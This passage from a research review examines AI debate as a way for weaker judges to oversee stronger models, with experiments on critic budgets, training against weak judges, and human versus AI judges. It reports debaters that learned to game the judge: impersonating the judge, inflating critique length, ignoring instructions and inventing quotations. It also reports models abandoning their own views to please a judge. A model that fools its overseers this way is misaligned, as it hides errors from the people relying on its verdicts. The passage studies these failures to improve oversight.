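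Debaters can also become too strong for their judge to evaluate reliably. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four oversight games, including debate. Debate succeeded most often at a fixed gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw. But every game succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Separate budgets for proposer and critic

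Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* comes closest to testing unequal budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers could calculate how often the winning solution would be right if the proposer used its best n solutions and the critic its best m critiques, for many values of n and m. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, each problem took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500.

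The critic always has to attack the solution, so its position is true only when the solution is wrong. Either the proposer or the critic can therefore be the honest side, depending on the solution. The experiment thus measures whether more computation for the critic leads to better solutions, which are what a developer ultimately wants from debate training.

Selecting solutions to programming problems to please the judge raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a single critique prevented this. Using the best of ten critiques instead of one made almost no further difference to accuracy in programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped considerably when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

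The experiment used only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. On five of ten programming problems, selecting the best of ten critiques improved the result because better critiques were more likely to contain an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best critique contained no such input, and selection made the result worse. These results suggest that extra computation helps the critic when it makes a refutation easier to find, but can otherwise make the critique more persuasive without making it more accurate.

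#### A refutation with the wrong number

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows that a judge may accept a refutation without checking it. A program uses a formula to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. The weaker critique tests the formula on a network with a center and two endpoints and calculates the right answer as 6, which matches the formula's result. It identifies no errors elsewhere. The judge gives the program a 59% chance of being right.

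The stronger critique tries the same network but miscalculates the right answer as 4. It concludes that the formula, which gives 6, is wrong, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. The right answer is 5, because one move reaches an endpoint and reaching the other takes four more on average. The program is wrong, so the judge reached the correct verdict, but the calculation behind it was faulty. An equally confident miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

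The debaters in this experiment had no private space to think. Critics often announced a flaw, realized it was not one, and moved on to another, so by the time they found a real error, the judge had reason to distrust them. An honest critic with a private thinking budget could discard its false starts before speaking. It is still unknown whether this would help honest critics more than it would help dishonest ones make their bluffs more convincing.

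Arcadia Alignment also tested whether the benefit came simply from using more tokens. It gave the proposer, with no critic, a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still produced more accurate solutions on programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking worked better on formal proofs.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study is the most direct test of what happens when training makes both debaters stronger. One debater, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem. The other, Bob, criticizes her solution in a few sentences, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is right. A single model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learns both roles. In the comparison method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge evaluates Alice's solution without Bob's criticism. The researchers use the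 known correct answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the right answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy she lost by learning from a fallible judge.

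The gain in peak accuracy is small, but with debate Alice stayed near her peak instead of getting worse. This matters because a developer who does not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training. Alice took longer to reach her peak with debate because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of the training examples taught her to solve problems.

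#### How Bob wins

Extra training also taught Bob dishonest ways to win. In early experiments with no word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave an honest Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, rewarding Bob for defeating Alice led him to disregard an instruction to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob began bluffing, for instance by inventing quotations from Alice's solution.

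Letting Alice reply to these attacks made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate and raised her own accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. The reply did not help with the ordinary judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing. An honest Alice may therefore need extra computation for a rebuttal mainly when the judge is too weak to recognize a bluff.

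In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared how well a debater learns to recognize the truth and to defend it. They trained Bob with the right answers and a fixed set of Alice's solutions. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. Persuading the judge took more work than recognizing the answer, as it did for the human experts in OpenAI's physics debates.

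Bob also had to keep learning alongside Alice. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train with her gave results no better than RLAIF. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critique was enough. The difference may be because choosing the best of 20 solutions puts little pressure on a critic, whereas a long training run gives Alice time to learn how to get past a critic that never changes.

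#### Training critics of critics

The closest large-scale practical use of these ideas is the 2025 training of proof critics by Shao and others, which Li and colleagues cite. A second model evaluates the first critic's objections, which gives that critic a reason not to bluff that Kenton and colleagues' Bob lacked. But this requires running another model, which can expose a false objection only if it can check the disputed step. The second model also doesn't help when the proof has a real flaw that no critic can find.

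### Arguing for what a model believes

Debates about factual questions test whether a true position is easier to defend than a false one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They recorded which side four models consistently took on 145 moral and controversial questions, then had the models argue both sides with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the side they had favored.

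However, another model compared single arguments without knowing which ones reflected the debater's beliefs, and it preferred the arguments against those beliefs. It rated them as clearer, more relevant and containing more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but doubt that this comparison applies to AI. They did not measure how much computation either kind of argument took.

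The judge's own opinions may explain much of the result. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued or which side each defended. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, they would win more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even if their arguments were no better. When the models could choose a side, they also often abandoned their own view if they expected the judge to disagree with it.

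### People and models as judges

A judge with a false belief gives the dishonest debater an advantage. Rahman and others tested this in 2025 with claims about COVID-19 and climate, using people with mainstream or skeptical views and AI judges designed to resemble them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question about that topic.

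Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which means the honest copy won 57.6% of debates. A single adviser did not improve accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used an older model and verified quotations, human judges chose the honest side 88% of the time. The questions and the selection of judges also differed, so the lack of verified quotations in the first experiment may explain only part of the gap. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

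Among AI judges that were not first given a false belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. With Gemma as judge, the dishonest debater won slightly more than half the time. A developer who replaces human judges with a small model to save money could therefore eliminate the honest side's advantage.

More computation can also help a dishonest debater find and exploit the judge's biases. Carro and colleagues cite recent theoretical work in which Voudouris and others find that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In their own experiment, Carro and colleagues found some support for diverse juries. When panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and given different backgrounds, discussed their verdicts, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.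 Discussion among seven copies of one model did not help, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

### How much computation the refutations took

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues, the honest debater could refute a lie with little computation. Both debaters had the whole story, so the honest one could answer a misleading quotation with another from the same few thousand words, and software confirmed that the quotation was real. Stronger models may find better quotations, but this does not show that they could find one false step hidden among millions.

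In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, Bob could often refute Alice by solving the problem himself, since the same model got around three-quarters of the problems right. He could then need only about as much computation as solving the problem directly. The judge's task was harder than in the theoretical protocols because it had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. A single faulty step did not settle that, so the judge might still have to work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues note that this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

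Programming problems come closer to testing computationally demanding refutation, because finding an input that breaks a program can take a long search. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that extra computation helps an honest critic on these problems only when it can feasibly find such an input. But the proposers were not trying to hide their bugs, and none of the arguments in the experiment were designed so that neither side could find the flaw. Arnesen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that stronger models will learn to make obfuscated arguments.

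Better tests are hard to build because the questions have to be difficult for the debaters, but the researchers have to know the answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes abandoning several programming and mathematics datasets because too many recorded answers were wrong, and finding others so easy that models got almost everything right. Factoring avoids both problems. Researchers can multiply two secret primes, ask which of several intervals contains a factor, and use larger primes to make the search longer. They could then give each side its own compute budget and measure how much the honest side needs, although the results might not carry over to questions that depend on human judgment.
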